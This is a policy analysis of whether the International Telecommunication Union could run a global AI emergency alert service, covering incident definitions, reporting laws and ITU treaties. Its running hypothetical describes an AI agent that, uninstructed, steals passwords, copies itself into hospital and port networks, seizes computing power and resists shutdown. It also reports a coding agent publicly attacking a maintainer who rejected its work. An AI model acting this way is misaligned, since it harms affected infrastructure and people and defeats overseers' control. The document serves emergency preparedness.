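# The International Telecommunication Union as host for global AI emergency alerts

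## What would a global AI alert body do, and why consider the ITU?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It has 194 member countries, and its work includes allocating radio frequencies and writing the technical standards that let countries' networks connect with each other. In recent years, legal scholars and policy institutes have argued that the UN needs a way to warn governments quickly when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm in more than one country. No such warning system exists. The ITU is a natural candidate to run one because it already works on emergency communications, but sending the warning is only one part of the job, and probably not the hardest part.

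An AI alert is an urgent warning to governments that an AI incident threatens, or may threaten, serious harm across borders. The alert body would receive reports of AI incidents, decide which warrant an alert, and send those alerts. The closest existing equivalents are the offices of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency that pass on warnings of epidemics and nuclear accidents. The alert body would not regulate AI companies, assign blame or repair affected computers.

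### Incident, emergency and crisis

Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* for the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The paper defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. If harm is plausible but has not happened, the paper uses the term AI hazard, which includes near misses. An incident is serious if, for instance, somebody dies or infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The most severe category is the AI disaster, which disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

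An alert is most useful somewhere between the hazard and the disaster, and the legal scholar Jon Truby offers a better term for that stage, "AI emergency". In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, published in TIME in December 2025, he defines it as an extraordinary event arising from AI that risks severe cross-border harm and exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. The definition deliberately covers cases in which officials only suspect that AI is involved, so that governments can act before the forensic work is complete.

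An emergency that nobody contains becomes a crisis, in which services have failed in several countries and governments are improvising. This corresponds roughly to what the OECD calls a "disaster". A chatbot that gives one patient dangerous advice has caused an incident, but foreign governments don't need an urgent alert about it. The alert body should send alerts during an emergency, preferably in its first hours, while most of the harm is still only plausible.

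Experts are still some way from agreeing on what counts as a serious AI incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a closed session in London in December 2025, where 36 experts from 12 countries discussed how to handle such incidents. They found that existing definitions conflict over whether to include near misses, deliberate misuse of a working system, and diffuse social effects such as job losses. An alert body would miss early warnings if its definition were too narrow and receive more reports than it could handle if it were too broad.

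### The chain an alert must pass

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to maintain its servers. The agent finds stored passwords and copies itself onto a supplier's machines, and from there into a hospital network and a port operator's systems in two other countries. The copies take over computing power and change settings in ways that make them hard to shut down, though nobody instructed the agent to do any of this.

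Someone first has to notice an AI emergency, and Truby expects the early signs to look like a generic outage or security failure. Engineers at the port would probably see strange logins and slow machines and think of ordinary malware. Detection has been poor so far. According to The Future Society, incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* identifies a further difficulty with openly released models, which anyone can modify and run with limited oversight. If the freight company's agent runs on such a model, the model's developer may be unable to observe it at all.

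Detecting an incident doesn't help other countries until somebody reports it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting duty for the United States. Before release, a developer would write a structured argument that its system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate containment. This works well when the developer sees the problem. In the hypothetical case, though, a freight company, a hospital and a port each have only part of the evidence, and three national authorities may receive three reports of what look like unrelated cyberattacks.

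Verification means combining those pieces and establishing that one AI agent is behind them. Investigators need logs, technical staff and, ideally, access to the model. The Future Society found that investigators often cannot tell which system was involved, how its users had modified it or where else it is running. It also found that confidentiality clauses usually stop developers and users from seeing each other's data.

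The body would then have to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to issue an alert. A false alarm might lead several governments to disconnect hospitals and ports unnecessarily, and they would take the next alert less seriously. A late alert would arrive after the agent had already reached their systems. RAND finds no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

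Once the alert body has decided to issue an alert, it must send a message that the right official in each country can read, act on and recognise as genuine, over a channel that the agent has not compromised. Truby suggests authenticated analogue methods such as radio as a fallback. The sender then needs an acknowledgement, because a message could sit unread in a ministry's inbox over a weekend, so Truby wants every country to name a contact point that works around the clock.

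Governments and companies would handle the response, revoking the stolen passwords, isolating infected networks and switching some equipment to manual control. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that much research covers how to prevent loss of control, but very little covers what to do after it. Chatham House (2026) recommends giving national AI safety and security institutes formal crisis-response mandates, with trigger conditions that governments define in advance. Few alerts would achieve much unless the recipients had something similar in place.

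### Which incidents would warrant an alert?

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, have tried to write down the missing thresholds and then to test them on real cases. They began with 27 candidate considerations from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through these in order:

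1. AI causation: whether AI was a causal factor, with a stated level of confidence. If it was not, the assessment ends.
2. Scope: whether existing rules exclude the domain, as they often do for military uses.
3. Immediate escalation: whether the case involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or loss of the developer's control. Any of these suffices, whether or not harm has followed.
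4. Pattern: whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones inside a set period, in which case the assessor treats them as one.
5. Harm: whether harm of a recognised type has occurred, and whether it reaches the top two of five levels of severity.
6. Cross-border spread: whether containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Irreversibility: whether permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
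8. Near miss: whether a narrowly averted incident has exposed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

Three outcomes are possible. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, either because it meets the third criterion or because severe harm is spreading across borders. "Alert" means that other countries should receive information or help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The labels can be confusing because an AI alert as defined above would normally follow from "escalate", while the "alert" outcome is closer to an advisory notice.

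Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and escalated five. In one, a group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. In another, users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, reaching a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other three were psychological harm among chatbot users, a set of influence campaigns by Russian military intelligence, and a network of more than 280 websites that planted Russian disinformation in the data used to train chatbots.

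Two cases were classified as "alert". In one, researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The other three cases were discarded: an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed role for AI, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

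The freight company's agent would go straight to "escalate" under the third criterion if it met the first, but the ricin case suggests that it might not. Gomez and colleagues discarded that case while AI's role was unconfirmed, and AI's role would be just as uncertain in the early hours of a spreading agent. Truby's definition would include both cases on credible suspicion. An alert body would have to choose between these approaches. Truby's seems safer for a fast-moving emergency, though it would produce more false alarms.

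The test is limited evidence. It covered only ten cases, and the people who designed the criteria also chose and judged the cases. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. Their account of the image and psychological-harm cases is also hard to follow. They report that grouping many small harms together put both cases over the severity threshold, but also that neither case reached the required level in any single category of harm. They seem to have relied partly on their own judgement where the scale was not enough.

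Their criticism of existing rules is more convincing. Most of those rules apply only after harm is confirmed, but a developer that detects the theft of its model's weights usually cannot see what the thieves do next. The WHO's rules avoid this problem by requiring a report of even a single case of smallpox. AI rules also tend to treat each incident separately, so they miss harm that builds up from thousands of small events. Some thresholds are unusable. For example, a developer cannot tell from its data whether it has infringed European fundamental-rights law. California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, are easy to apply but leave out a great deal. EU financial rules fall between these two, with triggers such as 100,000 affected clients or disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

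The last gap concerns harm with no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm would always meet a criterion based on whether harm exists and crosses borders. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud, but nobody yet has the agreed categories or continuous data for that. Such monitoring would suit a health or consumer regulator better than an emergency service.

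### What companies must already report

An international alert body would depend heavily on reports that companies already owe to national and regional authorities. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most hazards and have the least incentive to share it, so they argue that reports should be compulsory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the three sets of rules that matter most at present.

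California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. They have 15 days to report other critical safety incidents, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report an incident that has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, with a graduated scale for other harms. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

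These limits are long for an agent that can copy itself in minutes. A developer could wait until the fifth day to report a serious breach and still comply with the EU Code. It might also not have to report to California at first. Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 as requiring a report without confirmed harm only when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, so an agent that spread quietly and hurt no one could fall outside the law. The freight company only uses the agent, so it is not a frontier developer and has no duty under SB 53.

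The reports also go no further than the authority that receives them. To see them, a host would need arrangements with California, New York, the European Commission and China. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Zhang and colleagues describe official guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into four levels of severity. Chinese developers report to Chinese regulators, so an alert body without access to those reports would miss a good part of frontier AI.

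### Proposals for a UN system

Truby argues that the United Nations should oversee emergency preparedness. A UN mechanism would include countries outside the main alliances, help those with little AI expertise and lend legitimacy to extraordinary measures. Truby proposes linking existing arrangements, rather than creating a new agency, under a coordinator whom governments name in advance, with agreed triggers and a basic severity scale. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the Centre for International Law, NUS, summarises a second TIME article, which extends the argument to AI that escapes human control and calls for a single authorised channel for communication and containment.

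In an editor's note to *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), the finance site Naked Capitalism objects that the article treats panic as the real danger, when a breakdown that nobody can readily repair would be worse. The objection is partly fair, since an alert can't repair a power grid. But an early enough warning may keep other countries from suffering the same breakdown as the first country hit.

Other proposals divide the work differently. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), produced by the China-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several countries, recommends a platform mandated by the UN General Assembly. The platform would build on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, share information about cross-border risks and have emergency response mechanisms. Chatham House likewise suggests that this office could develop protocols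 for cross-border AI incidents, and notes that an institution can activate such protocols without waiting for a treaty. The South Asia Foresight Network's *A Race Against Time* reports that Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, wants a permanent observatory for artificial general intelligence that would give states early warning.

There appears to be no detailed published proposal to make the ITU the alert body. Truby's article does not name it, but cites telecommunications agreements that speed the deployment of emergency satellite equipment. The World Internet Conference mentions the ITU but assigns it technical standards and infrastructure. The case for the ITU therefore has to start from what the organisation is and already does.

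### The ITU and its organs

Twenty European states founded the ITU in Paris in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union. They wanted common rules and equipment because telegraph lines often stopped at national frontiers, where clerks had to copy out each message and hand it to the next country's network. Governments later added telephony and radio to the union's work, and they adopted its present name in 1932. In 1947 the union agreed to become a specialised agency of the UN. Its headquarters are in Geneva.

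The ITU has three Sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector manages the shared use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, the Standardization Sector writes technical standards, and the Development Sector helps poorer countries build and run networks. Countries belong as Member States. Companies and other organisations can pay to join the technical work as Sector Members, but they cannot vote on treaties.

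The ITU's highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, where all Member States meet every four years to set policy, amend the organisation's founding treaties and elect its leaders. The latest session, PP-26, took place in Doha in November 2026 and reopened Resolution 214, the conference's 2022 resolution on AI. Between sessions, a Council of 48 Member States governs the organisation. An elected Secretary-General heads its staff, the Secretariat. A Radio Regulations Board (RRB) of 12 elected members rules on disputes under the ITU's radio treaty.

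A conference of 194 countries or the Council could write the rules for alerts, but neither could decide at short notice, at any hour, whether an AI agent in a hospital network warrants one. The Secretariat would have to receive the reports and send the alerts. The Secretary-General or a small panel of experts might decide when to issue one. The closest model for such a panel inside the ITU is the Radio Regulations Board (RRB).

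### Seven tests for a host

The chain of steps, and the weak points in it, suggest what any host would need.

| Test | What the host needs | Steps that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Authority from its Member States to receive reports about AI and issue alerts | Report, decision |
| Reach | Working contact with nearly all governments and with the companies that build frontier AI | Report, transmission |
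| Message format | A standard form of warning that both people and machines can read | Transmission |
| Relay network | National contact points, on duty day and night, that confirm receipt and pass the alert on | Transmission, acknowledgement, response |
| Judgement | Experts who can tell an AI emergency from an ordinary cyberattack or outage | Verification, decision |
| Speed | Procedures that produce a decision within hours, including at weekends | Every step |
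| Trust | Governments and companies that will share sensitive information with the host and believe its alerts | Report, verification, response |

A host does not have to pass all seven without help. The ITU could use another organisation's message format or take technical advice from national AI safety institutes. Mandate and trust are harder to supply from outside, because both depend on what Member States are willing to let the ITU do.

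## Do the ITU's treaties give it a mandate over AI?

The ITU's treaties give it a good claim to carry an AI alert but a weak claim to decide whether an incident warrants one. Its two founding treaties, the Constitution and the Convention, don't mention AI. The Constitution sets out the organisation's purposes and main organs, and the Convention adds detailed rules for running it. The Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) rank below them and govern how countries use telecommunications. If these texts conflict, the Constitution prevails. Governments last amended the Constitution and the Convention in 2010, according to the notes in the ITU's *Collection of the basic texts adopted by the Plenipotentiary Conference* (2023). Any authority over AI therefore has to come from general wording that predates today's frontier AI.

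### The purposes and the definition

Article 1 of the Constitution begins with cooperation among Member States "for the improvement and rational use of telecommunications of all kinds". Other purposes include technical help for developing countries and the use of telecommunication services to encourage peaceful relations. The article then lists the ITU's tasks. An advocate of ITU alerts would start with the task of promoting measures "for ensuring the safety of life through the cooperation of telecommunication services". This covers safety achieved through such cooperation, typically a coastal radio station relaying a sinking ship's call. It doesn't make the ITU responsible for protecting life from every danger.

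Another of the ITU's tasks is to collect and publish information "concerning telecommunication matters". This would easily cover a bulletin about an AI agent that was disabling telephone exchanges, but not one about a model that gives good advice on making nerve gas. The most flexible clause calls for a "broader approach to the issues of telecommunications in the global information economy and society", in cooperation with other organisations. It could justify much joint work on AI, though its subject is still telecommunications.

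An annex to the Constitution defines telecommunication as sending, emitting or receiving signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, light or other electromagnetic means. "Intelligence" here has its old telegraphic sense of news or information. Sending an AI alert fits the definition whatever the alert's subject, and so does sending messages to a chatbot on a distant server. The definition does not naturally cover the model's computation between receiving a question and answering it. No government appears to have proposed treating the training of a model as telecommunication, though one could argue that it is, because chips in a data centre exchange signals by wire and optical fibre. That reading would bring nearly every computer in the world under the ITU.

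### Priority for urgent messages

Under Article 40, international telecommunication services must give absolute priority to messages about safety of life at sea, on land, in the air or in outer space. This obligation applies whatever the cause of the danger, so an alert about an AI agent shutting down hospital equipment would qualify just as a tsunami warning would. An alert about stolen model weights probably wouldn't qualify until someone could show a threat to life.

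The same article gives priority to exceptionally urgent messages from the WHO about epidemics. This is probably the best precedent in the Constitution for an AI alert. The WHO decides whether an outbreak is an emergency and the telecommunication services carry its message, but the ITU gains no authority over epidemics.

Other provisions help less. Article 46 obliges radio stations to accept distress calls ahead of all other traffic, to answer them and to act on them. Truby suggests radio as a fallback for sending alerts, but a warning from an office in Geneva is not the same kind of message as a distress call, which normally comes from a ship, an aircraft or a person in danger. Article 41 gives government messages priority where practicable, if the sender asks for it. Eligible senders include heads of state, ministers, diplomats and the UN Secretary-General, but not the heads of specialised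 agencies such as the ITU. The ITU's own alerts would have to rely on Article 40 or go out in the name of the UN Secretary-General. These provisions impose legal duties but don't change how email works, so an alert sent as an ordinary email would travel like any other.

Article 35 comes closest to an existing alert function. It lets a Member State suspend its international telecommunication service, wholly or in part, if it immediately notifies all other Member States through the ITU's Secretary-General. This duty would already apply to a government that cut its links to keep out a spreading AI agent. However, the government would have to report only the suspension, not the reason for it.

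### Carrying an alert and judging an AI system

Together, these provisions make a solid case that the ITU is permitted to help deliver an AI alert, because the organisation exists to deliver messages and the treaty does not restrict their subject. It is less clear whether the power to deliver an alert implies a power to assess the AI system behind it.

A ruling about another UN agency suggests that the ITU's treaties don't give it a mandate over AI. In 1993 the WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law. In 1996 the court declined to answer, by 11 votes to 3, because the question lay outside the agency's work. The judges accepted that international organisations have implied powers as well as written ones, and that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but it could do so whether or not their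 use was lawful. By the same reasoning, telecommunication services can deliver a warning without the ITU knowing how a model failed. The ITU could reasonably claim an implied power to check that an alert comes from the authority named on it, since a forged alert would defeat the purpose of the service. A power to decide whether that authority is right about the AI system would be much harder to justify.

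Supporters of a wider mandate can cite the Member States' practice since they wrote the Constitution. International law allows such practice to guide the interpretation of a treaty, and the Plenipotentiary Conference has passed resolutions on cybersecurity, the protection of children online, early warning of disasters and the use of telecommunications in pandemics. Article 1 mentions none of these subjects, but the conference took them up without needing an amendment. It could do the same with AI incidents.

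That practice also has limits. Resolution 130, which covers cybersecurity, directs the ITU to focus on technical and development work and leaves national defence, national security, content and cybercrime to each state. Many AI emergencies would raise questions of national security within the first hour. Governments kept the ITU out of those questions for cyberattacks, so there is little reason to think that the existing treaties allow it to address them for AI.

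### Two incidents

Suppose an employee of a biology company uses a frontier model on computers with no outside connection. The model supplies workable instructions for a biological weapon, and the employee makes a small quantity and disappears. Under the criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose, this would go straight to "escalate". But no signal left the building, so the incident itself involves no telecommunication, and the ITU would have no treaty basis for demanding a report, inspecting the model or estimating the danger. National authorities and the WHO would be better placed to do so. Once one of them decided to warn other countries, Article 40 would apply in full to the warning, because it would concern safety of life on land.

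The ITU has a stronger basis for acting in the case of the freight company's AI agent, which copies itself from a supplier's machines into a hospital and a port, because each copy travels as a transmission of signals. The agent may overload networks, and some governments may cut their links, which would require them to notify the others under Article 35. The ITU could publish technical information about the traffic, because that is clearly a telecommunication matter.

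Showing that a single AI agent caused three outages depends on logs and on evidence of how a model behaved on private servers. Article 6 requires Member States to apply the treaties in their own telecommunication offices and stations, and to impose them on the operators they authorise. Freight companies, hospitals and AI developers normally fall outside these categories. The ITU could therefore address the effects on networks but would have no right to the evidence about their cause.

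The ITU's claim to a mandate over an AI incident depends on how the incident spreads, and very little on how serious it is. The claim is stronger for a mildly disruptive agent on the internet than for a biological weapon made offline. An alert body with that mandate would have to establish how the harm spread before it could accept a report, and governments might not be able to wait that long. It would need a mandate that covers AI incidents however they spread.

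### How Member States wrote Resolution 214

Member States came closest to defining the ITU's role in AI with Resolution 214, which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest in 2022. The first draft came that August from CEPT, the regional body of European postal and telecommunication administrations, in *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). (ICTs are information and communication technologies.) The draft resolution's title tied AI to telecommunications and to the UN's development goals. Canada and the United States followed in September with *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022).

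The North American draft proposed that the ITU study how AI could make telecommunications more efficient and that it help spread the networks on which AI services depend. Under a separate clause, AI work "should remain within the mandate and core competencies of the Union". The draft also noted that the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had already produced guidance on trustworthy AI. Canada and the United States were thus offering the ITU a role in AI while leaving general questions about AI to other bodies.

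In October the conference combined the proposals in a working document, the ITU's *Consolidated proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The final resolution, the ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), keeps most of the North American structure. It moves the words "within its mandate and core competencies" to the start of the decisions, so that they apply to every decision. It instructs the Secretary-General to share information and advice, particularly with developing countries, and to look for opportunities to cooperate with other organisations. It also acknowledges that AI in telecommunications brings challenges as well as opportunities.

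Nothing in the resolution concerns AI incidents, alerts or safety. The North American text had offered a possible basis for a role in these areas by citing the ITU's responsibility for "building confidence and security in the use of ICTs", a task from the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. The adopted text refers only to the summit's tasks in general. The resolution supports sharing information about using AI to improve telecommunications. An advocate could argue that this covers an alert service, but a warning about a dangerous AI agent is a very different kind of information.

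The phrase about the mandate is also circular, because it limits the ITU to its mandate on AI without saying what that mandate is. Settling the point means returning to the Constitution. The Secretariat appears to read its instructions fairly broadly. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the Council in March 2026, groups the organisation's AI activities under three headings, one of which is "Standards and Policy".

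### The resolutions of 2024 and 2025

Two of the ITU's Sectors have since adopted AI resolutions of their own. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which directs the ITU's work on technical standards, met in New Delhi in October 2024. Governments' proposals differed on how far an AI resolution should go. Australia, Canada and the United States' *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024) proposed standards for AI "in support of telecommunications/ICTs". The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *New Res (AI)*, a proposal with a Chinese lead, called for standards to "ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications.

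The title of the ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) follows the Australian and North American wording almost exactly and mentions neither safety nor trustworthiness. But eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* lists "responsible, safe, and inclusive AI" among the priorities the assembly set. Work under Resolution 101 could give an alert body limited help, for example by producing a standard format for describing an AI failure in a telephone network. However, ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law, and agreeing on a format wouldn't give the ITU the job of receiving reports.

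The development conference in Baku added Resolution 91 in November 2025. Delegates worked on the ITU's *New resolution on AI Technologies in Telecommunication Development* (2025) in the last days of the meeting. Egypt proposed the text, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*, and it tasks the Development Sector with providing technical help and training, mainly in developing countries. A resolution of this kind directs the ITU's own work and creates no treaty duties for governments, so MEA Tech Watch overstates its force by calling it a "binding recommendation". Its most likely use for alerts would be to train officials who might one day receive them.

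### What happened in Doha

Six proposals to revise Resolution 214 reached PP-26, the Plenipotentiary Conference of November 2026. They came from the African Telecommunications Union (ATU), CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, the United States, and a group of three countries, China, India and Viet Nam. A week before the conference, the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski described the proposals in a CircleID article, *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. He considered them all modest except the American one.

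The American proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. It appeared on October 25, two weeks before the conference opened, as an addendum to the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026) reported in September that the State Department had told its diplomats in international organisations to use the new term in all communications.

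The new name could cause trouble in an alert system because AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who took the resolution literally might conclude that it no longer covered ordinary AI. The prohibition on supporting AI governance would matter more. An office that collects reports of AI incidents and rates their severity comes very close to governing AI, and the American wording would probably have ruled it out. The ITU might still have been allowed to carry another body's alerts as an ordinary telecommunication service, though opponents could have objected that even this "supports" governance.

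The outcome is not yet public. When the conference ended on November 27, the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, which should contain the revised resolutions. Only authorised users can access them, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Of the 194 Member States, 179 attended and 158 signed.

According to CircleID, the agreed priorities in the ITU's closing announcement include AI standards for security and interoperability, and better communications for disaster response. Governments evidently want the ITU to keep working on AI. Almost any version of Resolution 214 would allow work on technical standards, even the American one, which would ban work on AI governance, regulation and ethics. None of the priorities CircleID lists is a warning service for AI incidents.

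### Routes to a clear mandate

If Member States wanted the ITU to handle AI alerts, they could pass a resolution, revise the ITRs, or amend the Convention or the Constitution. For illustration, the table includes all 179 delegations in Doha as eligible voters, but a country can lose its vote, for example by falling behind on its contributions.

| Route | Vote needed | Ratification | Whom it binds |
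|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the Plenipotentiary Conference | More than half of delegations present and voting | None | The ITU's own organs; it can only invite governments to act |
| Revision of the ITRs | More than half of delegations present and voting, at a separate treaty conference | Consent of each Member State | Member States that consent |
| Amendment of the Convention | More than half of accredited delegations (90 of 179) | Yes | Member States that ratify |
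| Amendment of the Constitution | Two-thirds of accredited delegations (120 of 179) | Yes | Member States that ratify |

A resolution is the easiest of these. It could tell the Secretariat to keep a list of national contact points, pass on alerts and accept voluntary reports, but it couldn't compel anyone to report. Resolution 214, for example, "instructs" the Secretary-General but only "invites" Member States. Article 8 of the Constitution also limits the conference to policies that fulfil the purposes in Article 1, so a resolution that made the ITU a judge of AI systems would be open to legal challenge. A resolution on carrying alerts would not have that problem, and its main obstacle would be political. The conference prefers to adopt resolutions by consensus, so one determined group can weaken a text a great deal. A later conference can also reverse the resolution.

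Revising the ITRs could create binding duties. Richard Hill, a former ITU official, has pressed for this in the expert group that reviews the treaty. His *Call for AI Red Lines* (Hill, 2025) repeats a proposal from earlier submissions to replace Article 3.3 of the 2012 text, which deals with the routing of international traffic. Under the new wording, Member States would endeavour to ensure that AI systems "used for the international telecommunication network" are transparent, with their training data and architecture disclosed. They would also have to make the builders of such systems accountable for the outputs, and keep AI from gaining full autonomous control of critical network infrastructure.

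Hill links these provisions to a public appeal of September 2025, in which more than 300 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The appeal's examples include bans on systems that replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation and on systems that people can't shut down immediately after losing control. The freight company's agent fits those descriptions fairly well, but Hill's treaty text is much narrower. It would apply to an AI system that runs part of the international network, but not to an agent that only travels across it or to a model in an isolated laboratory. None of the three provisions requires anyone to report an incident. The submission is in Hill's name only and has no Member State as sponsor.

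A broader revision of the ITRs could add a reporting duty, but the Plenipotentiary Conference would first have to call a treaty conference, and the last one, in 2012, split the membership. A revision doesn't bind countries that reject it, so the duty might apply to many governments but not to those of the countries where companies build frontier AI. The ITRs also rank below the ITU's Constitution and couldn't by themselves extend the ITU's purposes. Before Doha, some governments wanted to reopen the treaty and others wanted to stop reviewing it. CircleID found no resolution of that dispute in the closing announcement.

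An amendment to the Constitution would settle the legal question most firmly. A short one could add AI alerts to Article 40, beside the WHO's messages about epidemics, which would secure priority for the alerts and leave the judgement to another body. A reporting duty, or a power to assess AI systems, would require much more text and probably a new purpose in Article 1. An amendment to the Convention needs fewer votes and could give the Secretariat new tasks, but it would still have to be consistent with the Constitution.

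Few governments seem interested in either kind of amendment. In March 2026 the United States proposed leaving both treaties unchanged, arguing that revised resolutions could alter the ITU's policies "more effectively and efficiently". In 2014 it had opposed any change to the preamble and Article 1. African governments, which had made AI and the ITRs two of their twelve priority areas (ATU, 2026), also concluded that the founding treaties should stay unchanged. ATU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) calls these treaties stable and coherent enough to meet present and future challenges.

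Proposed amendments must reach the ITU eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference opens. The deadline for Doha was March 9, 2026, and the next regular conference is due in 2030. Ratification would follow, and the amendments of October 2010 took effect only in January 2012. A new resolution of the full conference would also have to wait until 2030, unless the unpublished Doha texts already contain a useful provision. Until then, the Council could authorise a small trial in which the Secretariat passes on alerts from another body, if the revised Resolution 214 does not forbid it.

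## Which states and companies can the ITU reach?

The ITU can contact nearly every government and several of the companies that build frontier AI. But governments and companies don't have to tell it about AI incidents, so it is much better placed to send alerts than to learn that one is needed.

### Nearly every government

The ITU's 194 Member States are the 193 members of the UN and the Vatican. A ministry or telecommunications regulator in each one routinely deals with the ITU, so an alert body based at the ITU would start with an official contact in almost every country. The most important gap in membership is Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

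Smaller groups leave out far more countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharing information about incidents was a main topic of the AI discussions at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. A warning shared only within that group would not reach China, a hospital in Indonesia or a port in Peru.

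The ITU's contacts are mostly people who handle frequencies, licences and standards, and they may not know whom to call about an AI agent in a hospital network. The ITU has surveyed Member States on their AI policies and rules, and according to the ITU (2025) it has since added those questions to its regular survey of regulators. But officials can take weeks to answer a survey, so survey responses don't show how they would handle an urgent message.

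Universal membership also means that an alert would reach governments that might exploit it. A useful alert about the freight company's agent would describe how the agent gets into a network, and an intelligence service could use the same route before hospitals had closed it. Every government that received an alert about stolen model weights would learn that it could obtain a powerful model by finding the thief first. A universal alert about the Chinese-linked espionage that Gomez and colleagues escalated would also have gone to the Chinese government.

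The alert body could limit this risk by sending every country a short message about the danger and what to disconnect, and giving the technical details to fewer recipients. The short message would be enough for a port that only needs to cut its link to an infected supplier, but not for defenders who need the details to find the intruder in their own systems. Someone would also have to decide which governments receive the details, which would be awkward for an organisation in which each Member State has one vote.

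### Companies and their rights

The ITU describes itself as the only UN agency that companies can join. A record 1,048 companies, universities and other organisations were members at the end of 2025, according to the ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026). They held 1,386 memberships, because an organisation can join more than one Sector. Turnover is fairly high. The ITU gained 402 memberships and lost 263 between 2022 and 2025.

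Sector Members can take part in all the work of the Sector they join. Associates pay less and can join only one study group (a technical committee). The 181 academic members (as of December 2025) can work in all three Sectors for a single fee but cannot attend the Plenipotentiary Conference or the Council. The membership also includes international organisations such as the Red Cross and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a global association of cyber response teams.

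Sector Members have no vote but can ask to attend the Council as observers. A company needs its home government's approval to join the ITU, so the US or Chinese government could keep out an AI developer based in its country.

Cost is unlikely to stop a frontier developer from joining. The ITU's *Provisional participation of entities dealing with telecommunication matters* (2026) puts a full unit of contribution at 63,600 Swiss francs. The Sector Members it lists for 2025 pay between a sixteenth and a half of a unit for each Sector, or roughly 4,000 to 32,000 francs a year. A developer that does not join probably has little interest in telecommunication standards.

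### Which AI developers are members?

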